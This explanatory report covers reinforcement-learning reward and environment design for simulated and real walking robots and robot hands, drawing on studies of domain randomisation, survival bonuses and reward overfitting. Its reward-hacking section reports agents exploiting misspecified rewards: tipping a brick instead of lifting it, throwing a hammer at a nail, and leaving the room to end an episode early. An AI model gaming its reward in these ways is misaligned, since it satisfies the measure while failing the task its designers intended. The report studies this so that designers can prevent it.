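A few starting states can be enough for a simple task. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to throw a ball into a box, with each random seed fixing one position for the box. An arm trained on one seed did badly with new positions, but an arm trained on five did well. When the researchers put five boxes in the scene and told the arm which one was the target, even 100 seeds left a clear gap between training and test scores.

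They also ran a test that helps explain why variety reduces overfitting. They divided the states into regions and multiplied the reward in some regions by random factors, which differed from seed to seed. Agents trained with one seed learned to exploit the distorted reward. Agents trained with 100 seeds mostly learned the real task, and failed only when the distortion covered every region. Exploiting one seed's distortion adds little to the average return over 100 seeds, whereas doing the real task adds to the return under all of them. The same reasoning favours gait B over gait A.

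Agents trained on video games need many more environments. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end of the level. The only reward is a fixed amount for reaching the coin. (Later experiments moved the coin to find out what such agents had learned to pursue.) Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, with the same amount of practice each time, and tested them on new levels from the same generator. The table gives success rates for two neural networks.

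| Training levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels | Smaller network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 66.8% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 72.5% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 87.6% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | 90.0% |

An agent trained on 100 levels almost mastered them but failed a third of the new ones. The larger of the two networks tested needed about 4,000 training levels to come close to its best performance. The two networks did equally well on new levels after training on 100, but the larger one was 17 points ahead after training on 4,000, so the benefit of variety depends on whether the network can use it. Agents needed even more levels in a maze game, where success on new mazes rose from 68% with 1,000 training mazes to 99% with 128,000.

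Random actions can also add variety without adding levels. They push the agent off its usual path, much as varied starting states do. Cobbe and colleagues trained an agent on 500 levels and sometimes replaced its chosen action with a random one. This improved performance on new levels more than any of the standard methods they tried against overfitting.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to the 16 games of Procgen, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to an implicit curriculum, in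 which easy levels prepare the agent for hard ones.

One of their experiments separates the effect of variety from the effect of the obstacles themselves, which the 2017 comparison of hurdles and flat ground could not do. They trained agents on levels from the usual generator but always in the same order, starting again from the first level after each failure. The agents learned to play the first several levels in most games, but they did very badly when the levels came in random order, which shows that they had learned almost nothing of general use. They had met many obstacles of the right kinds, so what they lacked was variety. This result comes from games with images as input, though, and may not hold for a walker on a fixed hurdle course.

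### Randomised physics on a robot hand

The number of training levels affects performance on new levels of the same kind. Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot is a larger change, because no simulator reproduces friction, motor delays and sensor errors exactly. Domain randomisation varies these properties at random during training, in the hope that the real robot will behave like one more variant of the simulation.

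Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used this method at OpenAI to train a five-fingered hand. The reward was simple. The hand earned reward for bringing the object closer to its goal position, gained 5 for reaching the goal and lost 20 for dropping the object. The work went into the environment, where a procedure called automatic domain randomisation set the range of each physical property:

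1. Start with a single simulated environment that matches measurements of the real hand.
2. Choose one property, such as friction, and fix it at the edge of its current range, while drawing the others at random from theirs.
3. Run the policy and record how many goals it reaches.
4. After enough of these runs, move the edge outwards if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if it is below a lower one.

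The procedure resembles the terrain levels of the previous section, except that the easy cases stay in the mixture as the range expands. The researchers tested the policies on turning a block to one target orientation after another, and capped each trial at 50 successes. For each policy, they ran 500 trials in simulation and ten on the real hand.

| Training | Successes in simulation | Successes on the real hand |
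|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, largest run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies had the same network, settings and training time, so the difference on the real hand comes from the training environments. Their simulation scores were almost equal, but the policy that did worse on the real hand scored slightly higher. By the researchers' measure, the automatic ranges were on average about 1.6 times as wide as the range of conditions that the other policy could handle. Policies saved earlier in the automatic run did worse on the real hand, with 1.4 and then 3.2 successes, but they are weaker evidence about variety because they had also trained for less time.

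Ranges set manually can work too. An earlier policy trained this way averaged 18.8 successes on the hardware the team had tuned it for, but only 4.0 after changes to the robot hand and the rest of the set-up. Narrow ranges around the right values may be enough if someone keeps them up to date, while wider ranges give some protection against unplanned changes.

The clearest comparison comes from the vision network that estimated the position of the Rubik's cube. Without randomised images in training, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomised images, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees. The network learned from labelled images rather than rewards, but it shows the same pattern, in which varied training makes results slightly worse in the familiar setting and much better outside it.

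On the cube, the best policy completed an average of 26.8 of the 43 moves in a full scramble, and it finished the scramble in two of ten trials. The policy with manually set ranges averaged 1.8 moves. Akkaya and colleagues also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The best policy still completed several moves, though they did not measure how much worse it did. Even with a simple reward and wide variety, the largest run needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience, collected over several months.

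### Training on many bodies

More recent projects vary the robot's body. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) describes a single policy trained on 817 simulated bodies. The average reward on bodies outside the training set rose from 18 to nearly 30 as the number of training bodies increased, and collecting more data on a small set of bodies did not produce the same gain. The policy also controlled a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid without further training, and the four-legged robot walked on cobblestones and grass.

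The choice of robot bodies matters as well as their number. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), a policy for getting up after a fall succeeded in 37% of trials on an unfamiliar humanoid after training on one robot, and in 86% after training on four. With six robots, the rate dipped slightly. On a second unfamiliar humanoid, policies trained on one or two robots succeeded in less than 15% of trials. The paper concludes that extra bodies help only when they cover the space of possible bodies without large gaps. This fits the averaging argument, because adding a robot that differs from the target in every relevant way changes the average without providing practice useful to the target.

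*OmniAct* (2026) describes a similar limit. Training on more robot bodies improved the policy's results on unseen simulated bodies, but this seemed to help mainly with bodies resembling those in training. For a body near the edge of the training distribution, also giving the policy a description of how the robot's parts connect and move appeared to matter more.

### The costs of variety

Learning usually takes longer in a varied environment. When Akkaya and colleagues trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges, the wider ranges took longer to learn, and they expect training to fail altogether if the ranges are wide enough. Training was much faster when they expanded the range gradually. Reda and colleagues also found that wider starting ranges slowed learning for most bodies. This may be partly because different environments push the policy in different directions. On Procgen, Rainbow,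 which does not use policy gradients, hardly learned anything until Cobbe and colleagues averaged its updates over eight parallel workers.

Varied training can also lower performance without making the policy more robust. Zhao and colleagues trained simulated walkers under normal conditions or with one kind of variation at a strength of 0.2. They then tested both groups under that kind of variation, including at a strength of 0.4, and averaged each score over 12 trained policies.

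| Variation in the test | Strength | Trained under normal conditions | Trained with this variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the actions | 0.2 | 2,096 | 3,044 |
| Noise in the actions | 0.4 | 920 | 1,952 |
| Noise in the observations | 0.4 | 938 | 1,304 |
| Changed mass, wind, friction and gravity | 0.2 | 3,229 | 2,985 |
| Changed mass, wind, friction and gravity | 0.4 | 2,462 | 2,468 |

Training with noisy actions more than doubled the score under strong action noise and lowered it by only 2% in a test without noise. Training with changed physics brought no clear benefit for this walker, even when the changes were as strong as those used in training, and the return during training was 22% lower than under normal conditions. Across all five tasks, training with variation helped more often than not. So although the walker result shows that varied physics isn't guaranteed to help, it doesn't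 refute the case for using it.

Training scores are a poor guide to which policy is most robust. Zhao and colleagues compared seven variants of PPO on each task and found that, for most tasks and types of disturbance, the variants with higher training returns did worse when conditions changed. For the walker with noisy actions, the correlation between training return and robustness was −0.72. Designers who judge a varied training environment by its training score may therefore reject it for the wrong reason.

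A policy trained for many conditions can also become too cautious. For example, suppose a walker cannot tell dry ground from ice. Running earns 4 on dry ground but leads to a fall worth −10 on ice, while creeping earns 1 on both. If a share $q$ of the episodes is icy, running averages $4 - 14q$, which is less than 1 when $q$ exceeds about 21%. With ice in a quarter of the episodes, the best single gait is therefore creeping, although running would earn four times as much on dry ground. This policy would get a perfect score on a robustness test that only counted falls. The designer can make it less cautious by reducing the share of ice or the penalty for falling, but either change gives bad conditions less weight in training.

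Variety gives much weaker protection outside the range the agent has practised. A context that never occurs in training adds nothing to $J(\pi)$, so two policies with the same average can behave completely differently there. How quickly performance declines depends on what changes. In their throwing task, Zhang and colleagues multiplied the starting state by increasing factors. A policy trained on 100 seeds scored −49.7 under normal conditions, −50.3 with a factor of 20 and −58.9 with a factor of 100 (closer to zero is better).

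Noise in the observations did much more damage. A policy trained on five seeds scored −52.3 without noise and −106.3 with the strongest noise, almost as low as the −114.8 of a policy trained on one seed. Training with different box positions had hardly protected it against this noise. This may also explain why the hurdle-trained policies of 2017 did better on slopes and slippery ground only in some cases. Their training had varied the obstacles but not the friction or the slope.

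### Memory instead of compromise

The cautious walker creeps on dry ground because it has to use one gait for two conditions. If it could tell the conditions apart, it could run when the ground is dry and creep when it isn't. In the earlier example, a walker that uses gait A on flat ground and gait B on rough ground averages 9, compared with 8.5 for B alone. The best policy for a varied environment may therefore be a rule for choosing between behaviours.

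Sometimes the agent can observe the relevant difference directly. The quadruped of 2017 could sense the shape of the ground, so it could walk around some obstacles and climb others. Friction, mass and motor strength are harder, because a single observation seldom reveals them. The agent has to infer them from the results of its own actions. A foot that slips after a normal push suggests ice, but the agent can use that evidence on the next step only if it remembers the slip. A policy without memory chooses its action from the current observation alone:

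$$\pi(a_t \mid o_t) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$. The policy on the right can respond differently to the same posture depending on what happened earlier. Designers either give the policy a list of recent observations and actions or use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the history from one step to the next.

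Suppose the walker needs the first tenth of an episode to identify the ground and can do so with either gait. If it starts with B and then switches to the better gait, it averages 8.95. If it starts with A, it averages 8.7, because A does so badly on rough ground. Training therefore rewards the agent for starting cautiously and speeding up once it has learned enough, rather than staying cautious throughout.

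The robot hand's policy had a recurrent network, and Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that it adapted in this way. In 10,000 simulated trials, they timed each of 50 flips of the Rubik's cube. The hand sped up by about 1.6 seconds over the first several flips, to around 4 seconds per flip. A better grip could explain this, so they also erased the network's memory after the 10th and 30th flips without changing the cube or the physics. The next flip took longer, and then the hand sped up again. Changing the physics while leaving the memory intact also slowed the hand, and made it more likely to fail than erasing the memory did, presumably because the policy was relying on outdated information.

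They then trained a small separate network to read the policy's memory and predict whether a physical property was above or below average. At the start of a trial it did little better than chance. Later it was right more than 80% of the time for the size of the cube, but only 50–60% of the time for its mass. No one had trained the policy to record either property. The policy seems to have kept track of size because size affects how the fingers must move, while mass made less difference to the task.

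Memory only partly compensated for changed conditions. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through a trial, failures rose sharply and then declined as the policy adjusted, but it still performed slightly worse than in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. In those trials, it performed worse than with a fully working hand.

Zhao and colleagues' walkers had no memory of earlier steps, so they had to learn a single way of walking that worked for every combination of mass, wind, friction and gravity. This may be one reason training on varied physics helped them so little, although their small networks and limited training time could also explain it. Training the same walkers with and without memory, on both fixed and varied physics, would show how much of the problem came from having to use one way of walking for all conditions.

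## How small changes to the reward change behaviour

Changing a single number in the reward can change behaviour even when the environment stays the same. Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step without a fall, with ten runs for each value. They tested all the policies without the bonus so that the scores were comparable. Walkers trained with a bonus of 1, the default, scored far higher than the others. Those trained without a bonus tended to fall forward, and those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced on the spot and never stepped forward.

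### Why the size of the survival bonus matters

An invented example shows how one constant can have such different effects. It uses Reda and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99 and ignores the minor reward terms. The table gives the discounted return of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Bonus 0 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive: earns 1.5 per step for progress, falls after 40 steps | 50 | 83 | 215 |
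| Stand still: earns nothing for progress, never falls | 0 | 100 | 500 |
| Clumsy walk: earns 0.7 per step for progress, falls after 100 steps | 44 | 108 | 361 |
| Steady walk: earns 2 per step for progress, never falls | 200 | 300 | 700 |

Steady walking earns the most in every column, so all three rewards correctly rank it first. But an untrained walker has to walk clumsily before it can walk steadily. With no bonus, a clumsy walk earns less than a dive, and with a bonus of 5 it earns much less than standing still. The clumsy walk is the best option available to an untrained walker only when the bonus is 1.

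The bonus also determines how reliable a walk must be before it is worth the risk. Let $v$ be the reward for progress per step, $b$ the bonus and $q$ the chance of falling on any step. Walking then has a return of $(v+b)/(1-\gamma(1-q))$ and standing has a return of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking is better when

$$q < \frac{v}{99\,b}$$

For a walker that earns 2 per step for progress, the limit is about one fall in 50 steps with a bonus of 1 and about one fall in 250 steps with a bonus of 5.

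When most rewards are negative, an agent can do better by ending the episode early. Irpan repeats a colleague's story about an agent that was supposed to navigate a room and learned to walk out of bounds. Leaving ended the episode without a penalty, so the agent avoided the further negative reward it risked by staying.

A survival bonus isn't always necessary. The 2017 planar walker and quadruped learned to move without one, although the walker's reward included posture terms that partly served the same purpose. Reda and colleagues also used a different algorithm, TD3, which learns to predict the return of each action and reuses old experience. Their experiment shows that the bonus can matter a great deal, but its best value will differ between set-ups.

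### Changes that leave the reward alone

Other settings can affect behaviour just as much. Reda and colleagues cite experiments by Abdolhosseini (2019), who trained simulated bodies with torque limits between 0.6 and 1.6 times the default. Stronger bodies earned higher returns, while weaker ones were more likely to get stuck in a local optimum and, below a certain limit, could not walk at all. However, high limits also make unnatural movements more likely. Reda and colleagues suggest starting with strong joints to help the agent discover a good gait, then gradually weakening them.

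They also tested how often the policy should choose a new action. The walker and the one-legged hopper learned best when they chose one at every step, the ant when it held each action for two steps, and the humanoid when it held each for three or four. HalfCheetah was not very sensitive to this. Holding an action for longer probably makes random exploration less jittery, but it gives the policy fewer chances to correct a stumble. If the discount applies once per action, holding actions longer also makes the agent look further ahead in simulated time, which changes the value of the survival bonus.

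Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can stop an agent from learning. Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested this with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). On HalfCheetah, the agent failed to learn when they multiplied the rewards by less than 0.01. The effect varied across bodies and depended on whether the network normalised its internal signals. A likely reason is that a neural network has to predict the returns, and the same learning settings may not suit both very large and very small numbers.

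The training software of 2017 avoided this problem by rescaling rewards automatically. But rescaling would not help a walker with a badly chosen survival bonus, because it doesn't change the ratio between the bonus and the reward for speed.

Henderson and colleagues found large effects from other technical choices too. With PPO, the hopper scored 2,790 on average when its policy network had two layers of 64 units, and 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units. They also ran two implementations of TRPO with the same settings. The first scored higher on HalfCheetah (3,576 against 1,046), but the second scored higher on the hopper (2,965 against 2,021).

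Some apparent effects of a reward change may be due to luck. Henderson and colleagues trained an agent on HalfCheetah ten times with identical settings, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked like results from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test ($p = 0.0016$). According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), researchers at the time usually relied on five runs or fewer. A designer who changes a reward term and compares five runs of each version could therefore easily mistake luck for an effect of the reward.

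### Reward hacking

When an agent learns a strange behaviour, it helps to compare that behaviour's return with the return of the intended one. In the clearest cases of reward hacking, the strange behaviour has the higher return. The problem is then the reward, and a better search would only find the same behaviour sooner.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes virtual creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. The evolutionary algorithm could change the creatures' bodies as well as their movements. When it selected for speed, some creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and a few added a somersault to get further. A rigid body that topples moves its centre of mass forward by about half its height. The fall time grows only with the square root of the height, so a creature four times as tall moves forward about twice as fast on average during the fall.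 In a later project, Krcah bred creatures to jump as high as possible, and some fell and turned upside down instead.

Reinforcement learning produces similar behaviour in bodies that cannot grow. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) describes a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. According to Irpan, the reward for lifting depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and one policy learned to tip the brick over, which raised that face without lifting the brick. DeepMind attributes such behaviours to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. In this case, both may have contributed. If the reward kept rising with height, lifting the brick properly would have earned more than tipping it, and a better search might have found that solution.

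Adding a reward term to fix one unwanted behaviour can produce another. In another of Irpan's second-hand stories, a simulated hand earned reward for driving in a nail and learned to punch it with its fingers and palm. The researcher added a term to encourage picking up the hammer, and the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail.

Varied terrain removes an exploit only if the exploit stops working on some of the terrain. Toppling forward works on grass, gravel and gentle slopes, whereas walking gets harder on rough ground, so varied terrain could make toppling more rewarding relative to walking. Varying the environment is more useful against exploits that depend on a peculiarity of one environment, such as the distorted rewards in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

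A short formula does not by itself prevent reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a mathematical analysis, shows that seemingly natural ways of simplifying a reward can allow it. Sims's creatures exploited a speed reward that was about as simple as a reward can be.

### Local optima

Irpan considers poor local optima much more common than reward hacking. His example is a HalfCheetah that was rewarded for its speed and learned to move forward on its back. He guesses that it first found that falling forward earned more than standing still, and then that using a burst of force to turn the fall into a backflip earned slightly more. Once it reliably landed on its back, wriggling forward was easier to learn than getting up and running. Running would have earned more, so the reward ranked the two behaviours correctly.

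A local optimum can be hard to spot from the returns. Henderson and colleagues describe a simulated swimmer that can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without really swimming. Its learning curve rises and levels off like a successful agent's, so they recommend showing videos of the learned behaviour alongside the returns.

Varied terrain is more likely to help here, because it can make the inferior behaviour less rewarding. Suppose a body that slides on its back earns 3 on flat ground and 0 on a hurdle course, while one that runs clumsily earns 2 on flat ground and 1 on hurdles. If a share $q$ of the episodes has hurdles, sliding averages $3 - 3q$ and clumsy running averages $2 - q$, so running earns more once more than half of the episodes have hurdles. But if the clumsy runner cannot cross any of the hurdles, running averages only $2 - 2q$, which is less than sliding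 for any mixture of the two terrains. The obstacles must therefore be low enough for a poor version of the intended behaviour to get over some of them.

Irpan suggests that the variations in the 2017 courses made the task easier to learn, although the humanoids still sometimes seemed to get stuck.

Varied starting states may also help. In one experiment by Reda and colleagues, the policy chose target angles for the joints, and a simple controller converted them into torques. This made it easy to learn to stand still and collect the survival bonus, since one fixed set of angles can hold the body upright. They therefore trained the agent from a wider range of starting postures first, and returned to the standard start once it had mastered a basic gait. A body that starts off balance cannot rely on a single posture. This was a practical fix, and they did not use it to test the effect of variety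 under controlled conditions.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

A reward can also work well with one learning algorithm and badly with another. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) calls this overfitting the reward and studies it in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

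Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores during training. They then changed one setting and ranked the rewards again. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, with 1 for identical order and about 0 for no relationship. Tau was 0.07 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, which means that, ties aside, they put two rewards in the same order only about 54% of the time. Tau was 0.11 between the rankings for two learning rates.

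They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by human experts. One reward scored about 232,000 with DDQN, a method based on predicting returns, and 107 with A2C, a policy-gradient method. They had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so some of it was probably luck. In 30 new runs with each algorithm, the averages were still far apart, at about 139,000 and 15,000.

The low correlations may overstate the problem for carefully designed rewards. Most of the 5,196 rewards came from trying combinations of set values, and the ranking of rewards that all work badly may be mostly random. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour is best, so a drop in score doesn't always mean the agent failed to learn. The experiment also gives some support to simple rewards, because for both PPO and A2C the best of the 107 rewards was the true score, which is 1 for each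 step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Experts nevertheless tend to reward more than the true score. Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Nearly all (97%) shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone. Twenty-two people tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had overfitted the reward, meaning they had tried and rejected another that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm.

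The layout also affected how well the experts' rewards worked. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the optimal policy for 83% of the rewards scored as well as the optimal policy for the true score. When they were in opposite corners, this was true of only 47%. One participant gave 0.5 for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty. On that participant's grid, the food was three to nine steps from the water. The agent had a 73% chance of travelling three steps without becoming thirsty, and a 39% chance of travelling nine. When the food was nine steps away, the best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and keep collecting the 0.5.

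This is the closest published evidence on how reward details interact with environment diversity, and it counts against the 2017 suggestion. A wider range of layouts exposed flaws in the rewards that the easy layouts had hidden. A designer who checks every layout can then find the flaws, but the variety does not fix them. Varied environments also do not make a reward less dependent on a particular discount factor or algorithm. To guard against that dependence, the designer would have to test the reward with several of each.

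### Automated reward design

A language model can automate the trial and error by writing the reward. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives the model a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment. The model writes several reward functions as code, the system trains a policy with each, and the model uses the training results to write improved versions. A 2024 successor, DrEureka, also had the language model choose the ranges for domain randomisation, which automated part of the environment design. Such systems can try far more rewards than a person can. But if they judge every candidate with the same algorithm and settings, they can overfit the reward in the way Booth and colleagues describe.

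An evolutionary algorithm can instead adjust the numbers in a fixed formula. Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used this approach to make policies work under unfamiliar physics. Their method, GERS, trains in one environment but tunes the reward for performance in others:

1. Train a policy with the original reward in the standard environment for 30 million steps.
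2. Generate 60 new rewards by adding a weighted sum of the agent's observations and actions to the original formula, with different weights each time.
3. Train a copy of the policy with each new reward for about 82,000 steps, still in the standard environment.
4. Score each copy with the original reward in 25 validation environments, where two physical properties, such as torso mass and floor friction, range from 0.1 to 3 times their normal values.
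5. Continue from the best copy, shift the weights towards those that scored well, and repeat for up to 100 rounds.

The two gaits from the previous section show why this could work. On flat ground, gait A earned only 1 more than gait B, which copes far better with rough ground. If an extra term reduces A's reward by 2, perhaps by penalising low feet, training on flat ground favours B. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which term will help, because they can find out from the validation scores.

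Usaratniwart and colleagues tested the policies in 100 new environments and compared GERS with domain randomisation, which trained policies directly on the standard environment and the 25 validation environments. They averaged the scores over five runs.

| Body | Standard environment, original reward | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
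| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS did better than ordinary training on every body and about as well as domain randomisation overall. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but with five runs per method none could have been, because the corrected threshold was 0.00625 and the smallest possible $p$-value from the test is 2/252, or about 0.0079. GERS reached this value against ordinary training on the pendulum and the hopper, which means every GERS run beat every ordinary run on those two bodies.

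The cause of the improvement is less clear. GERS repeatedly keeps whichever of 60 policies scores best in the validation environments, and this selection could improve the results even if the reward never changed. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge this and propose repeating the procedure with a fixed reward. GERS also used up to 490 million training steps after the first stage, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. The results suggest that reward design can improve generalisation, but GERS still needs varied environments to choose the reward. It mainly helps designers who can score policies in those environments but cannot train in them.

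### Testing reward changes on varied terrain

No published study appears to have trained the same body with several versions of a reward on both plain and varied terrain. Such an experiment could train a planar walker with each of five survival bonuses between 0 and 5. The walker would train on flat ground, on one fixed course of low hurdles, and on randomly generated hurdles of different heights. The fixed course would help separate the effect of variety from the effect of having obstacles at all. Repeating the experiment with a second discount factor would show whether the results depend on it.

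Running each combination 20 times would take 600 training runs. If each run took 20 minutes, roughly what Rudin and colleagues needed for their four-legged robots, the full set would take 200 hours on one graphics processor.

All the policies would then attempt the same test courses, including flat ground and unfamiliar obstacles. For each training terrain, the researchers would calculate the average distance covered under each bonus, then divide the standard deviation of the five averages by their mean. If Heess and colleagues were right, this ratio would be smaller after training on varied terrain. The researchers would also have to check that the walkers learned to move, because five rewards that all led to standing still would look consistent. Videos or measurements of the gaits would show whether walkers that covered similar distances moved in different ways.

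The earlier formula suggests that the survival bonus could matter more on varied terrain. Suppose a trained walker earns 2 per step for progress on both terrains, but falls once in 400 steps on flat ground and once in 100 steps among hurdles. On flat ground, walking is better than standing still whether the bonus is 1 or 5. Among the hurdles, walking is better with a bonus of 1, but standing still is better with a bonus of 5. Other details, such as the exact torque penalty, might matter less on varied terrain because obstacles rule out many of the odd gaits that work on flat ground. The experiment should therefore vary the torque penalty as well as the bonus, with separate results for each.

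## Reward design on walking robots

A simulated walker can shake its joints, slap its feet on the ground and land on its knees without damaging anything. Heess and colleagues' agents ran only in simulation, so their rewards did not have to protect motors or gearboxes. A policy for a real robot must also keep the machine intact and move in a way people nearby can tolerate. Many designers have therefore returned to long reward formulas, while others have kept the reward short and handled hardware constraints in other ways.

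### What the simulator leaves out

Training in simulation favors any behavior that earns reward there, even if it works badly on a real robot. Simple simulated motors deliver the requested torque immediately and never heat up or wear out. Suppose a policy sends a knee motor 50 commands per second, one to bend and the next to straighten. In simulation, the two commands nearly cancel, and the robot may even use them to balance. A real motor responds late, so the corrections take effect at the wrong moment, and the leg vibrates, heats up and makes noise.

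On flat simulated ground, a robot can glide its foot a millimetre above the surface, which takes less effort than lifting it higher. On carpet, the same foot catches and the robot trips. Sensor delays also cause errors. Zhuang, Fu and colleagues point out in *Robot Parkour Learning* (2023) that a robot moving at 1 metre per second misjudges the distance to an obstacle by 20 centimetres if its camera images arrive 0.2 seconds late.

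Domain randomisation helps with differences that make a robot fall or slow down. It adds no cost to a gait that moves well while grinding down the gears, so designers usually add reward terms for that. Luo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PIE*, use two terms to discourage jerky commands:

$$(a_t - a_{t-1})^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a_t - 2a_{t-1} + a_{t-2})^2$$

Here $a_t$ is the command to a joint at step $t$. If the command goes from 0 to 0.1 to 0.2, the last step adds 0.01 to the left expression and nothing to the right one. If it goes from 0 to 0.1 and back to 0, the last step adds 0.01 to the left expression and 0.04 to the right one. The right expression therefore penalises reversals, which make a leg shake, but not steady movement.

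### Short and long rewards side by side

Zhuang and colleagues trained a Unitree A1, a low-cost four-legged robot, to climb, leap over gaps, crawl under barriers, tilt its body to squeeze through slits, and run. The main reward for all five skills was

$$r = -\alpha_1 |v_x - v_{\text{target}}| - \alpha_2 v_y^2 + \alpha_3 e^{-|\omega|} - \alpha_4 \sum_j (\tau_j \dot{q}_j)^2 + 2$$

The robot earns the most reward when it moves forward at the target speed $v_{\text{target}}$ without drifting sideways ($v_y$) or turning ($\omega$). The sum penalises the square of each joint's mechanical power, where power is torque $\tau_j$ times speed $\dot{q}_j$. The final 2 is a survival bonus. No term is specific to jumping or crawling, yet the real robot climbed onto 40-centimetre obstacles and leapt over 60-centimetre gaps in 80% of trials each, and crawled under 20-centimetre barriers in 90%. After a failed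 climb, it sometimes pushed itself back to get a run-up and tried again, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

This is good evidence that skills can emerge on hardware without specific rewards, but simple rewards and varied environments were not enough on their own. In simulation, policies that faced solid obstacles from the start never learned to climb or leap. Zhuang and colleagues first let the robots pass through the obstacles and penalised them for it, then made the obstacles solid. After this training, success rates in simulation rose to 95% for climbing and 82% for leaping. The penalty had two terms, one for how much of the body was inside the obstacle and one for how deep it was. Both were multiplied by forward speed, because a robot could otherwise reduce its total penalty by sprinting through.

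Cheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots*, used the same model of robot and a reward even closer to the one for the 2017 humanoid:

$$r = \min(\langle v, d \rangle,\; v_{\text{cmd}})$$

Cheng and colleagues trained a robot that jumped onto a 50-centimetre box and across an 80-centimetre gap. They rewarded its speed towards the next waypoint, capped at a commanded speed. They call this term sufficient for diverse parkour behaviour, but they also added a penalty for stepping near edges, a term for walking on the front legs that an operator can switch on, and a set of regularisation terms from an earlier project.

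The same contrast exists among humanoids. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained two models of humanoid to follow commanded speeds and turning rates with fewer than ten reward terms. They write that humanoid rewards often have 20 or more. *CAP* (2026) uses one of these longer rewards for a humanoid that crosses stairs, gaps and hurdles even when its camera image is partly corrupted.

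*CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) sorts the parts of a reward by whether they define the task, keep the movement safe and transferable to the robot, or impose a style. The table follows this scheme and counts energy separately.

| System | Robot | Task | Safety | Energy | Style and posture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | Four-legged | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
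| Cheng and colleagues | Four-legged | 1 | 1 | not listed | 1 | 3, plus borrowed terms |
| Luo and colleagues | Four-legged | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Seo and colleagues | Humanoid | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| *CAP* | Humanoid | 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | at least 20 |

Some terms could go in more than one column. An upright torso, for example, both looks better and prevents falls. The totals also depend on how finely one divides the formula. Rudin and colleagues count nine terms in their 2021 reward, while Chane-Sane and colleagues count about a dozen in the same reward.

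The number of task terms hardly varies, so short and long rewards differ mostly in their safety and posture terms. Rewards of both lengths have worked on real robots. The humanoid in *CAP* completed 39 of 40 indoor trials with a clear or partly covered camera. But the systems differ in their bodies, sensors and terrain, so their success rates cannot show how many reward terms a robot needs.

A reward with a short formula can also require tuning for different terrains. Zhuang and colleagues kept the same formula across terrains but changed its weights. The energy weight was ten times higher for crawling than for climbing or leaping, and the weights on passing through obstacles varied by a factor of 20. Their reward was therefore not simple in the strict sense, which requires the weights to stay the same too.

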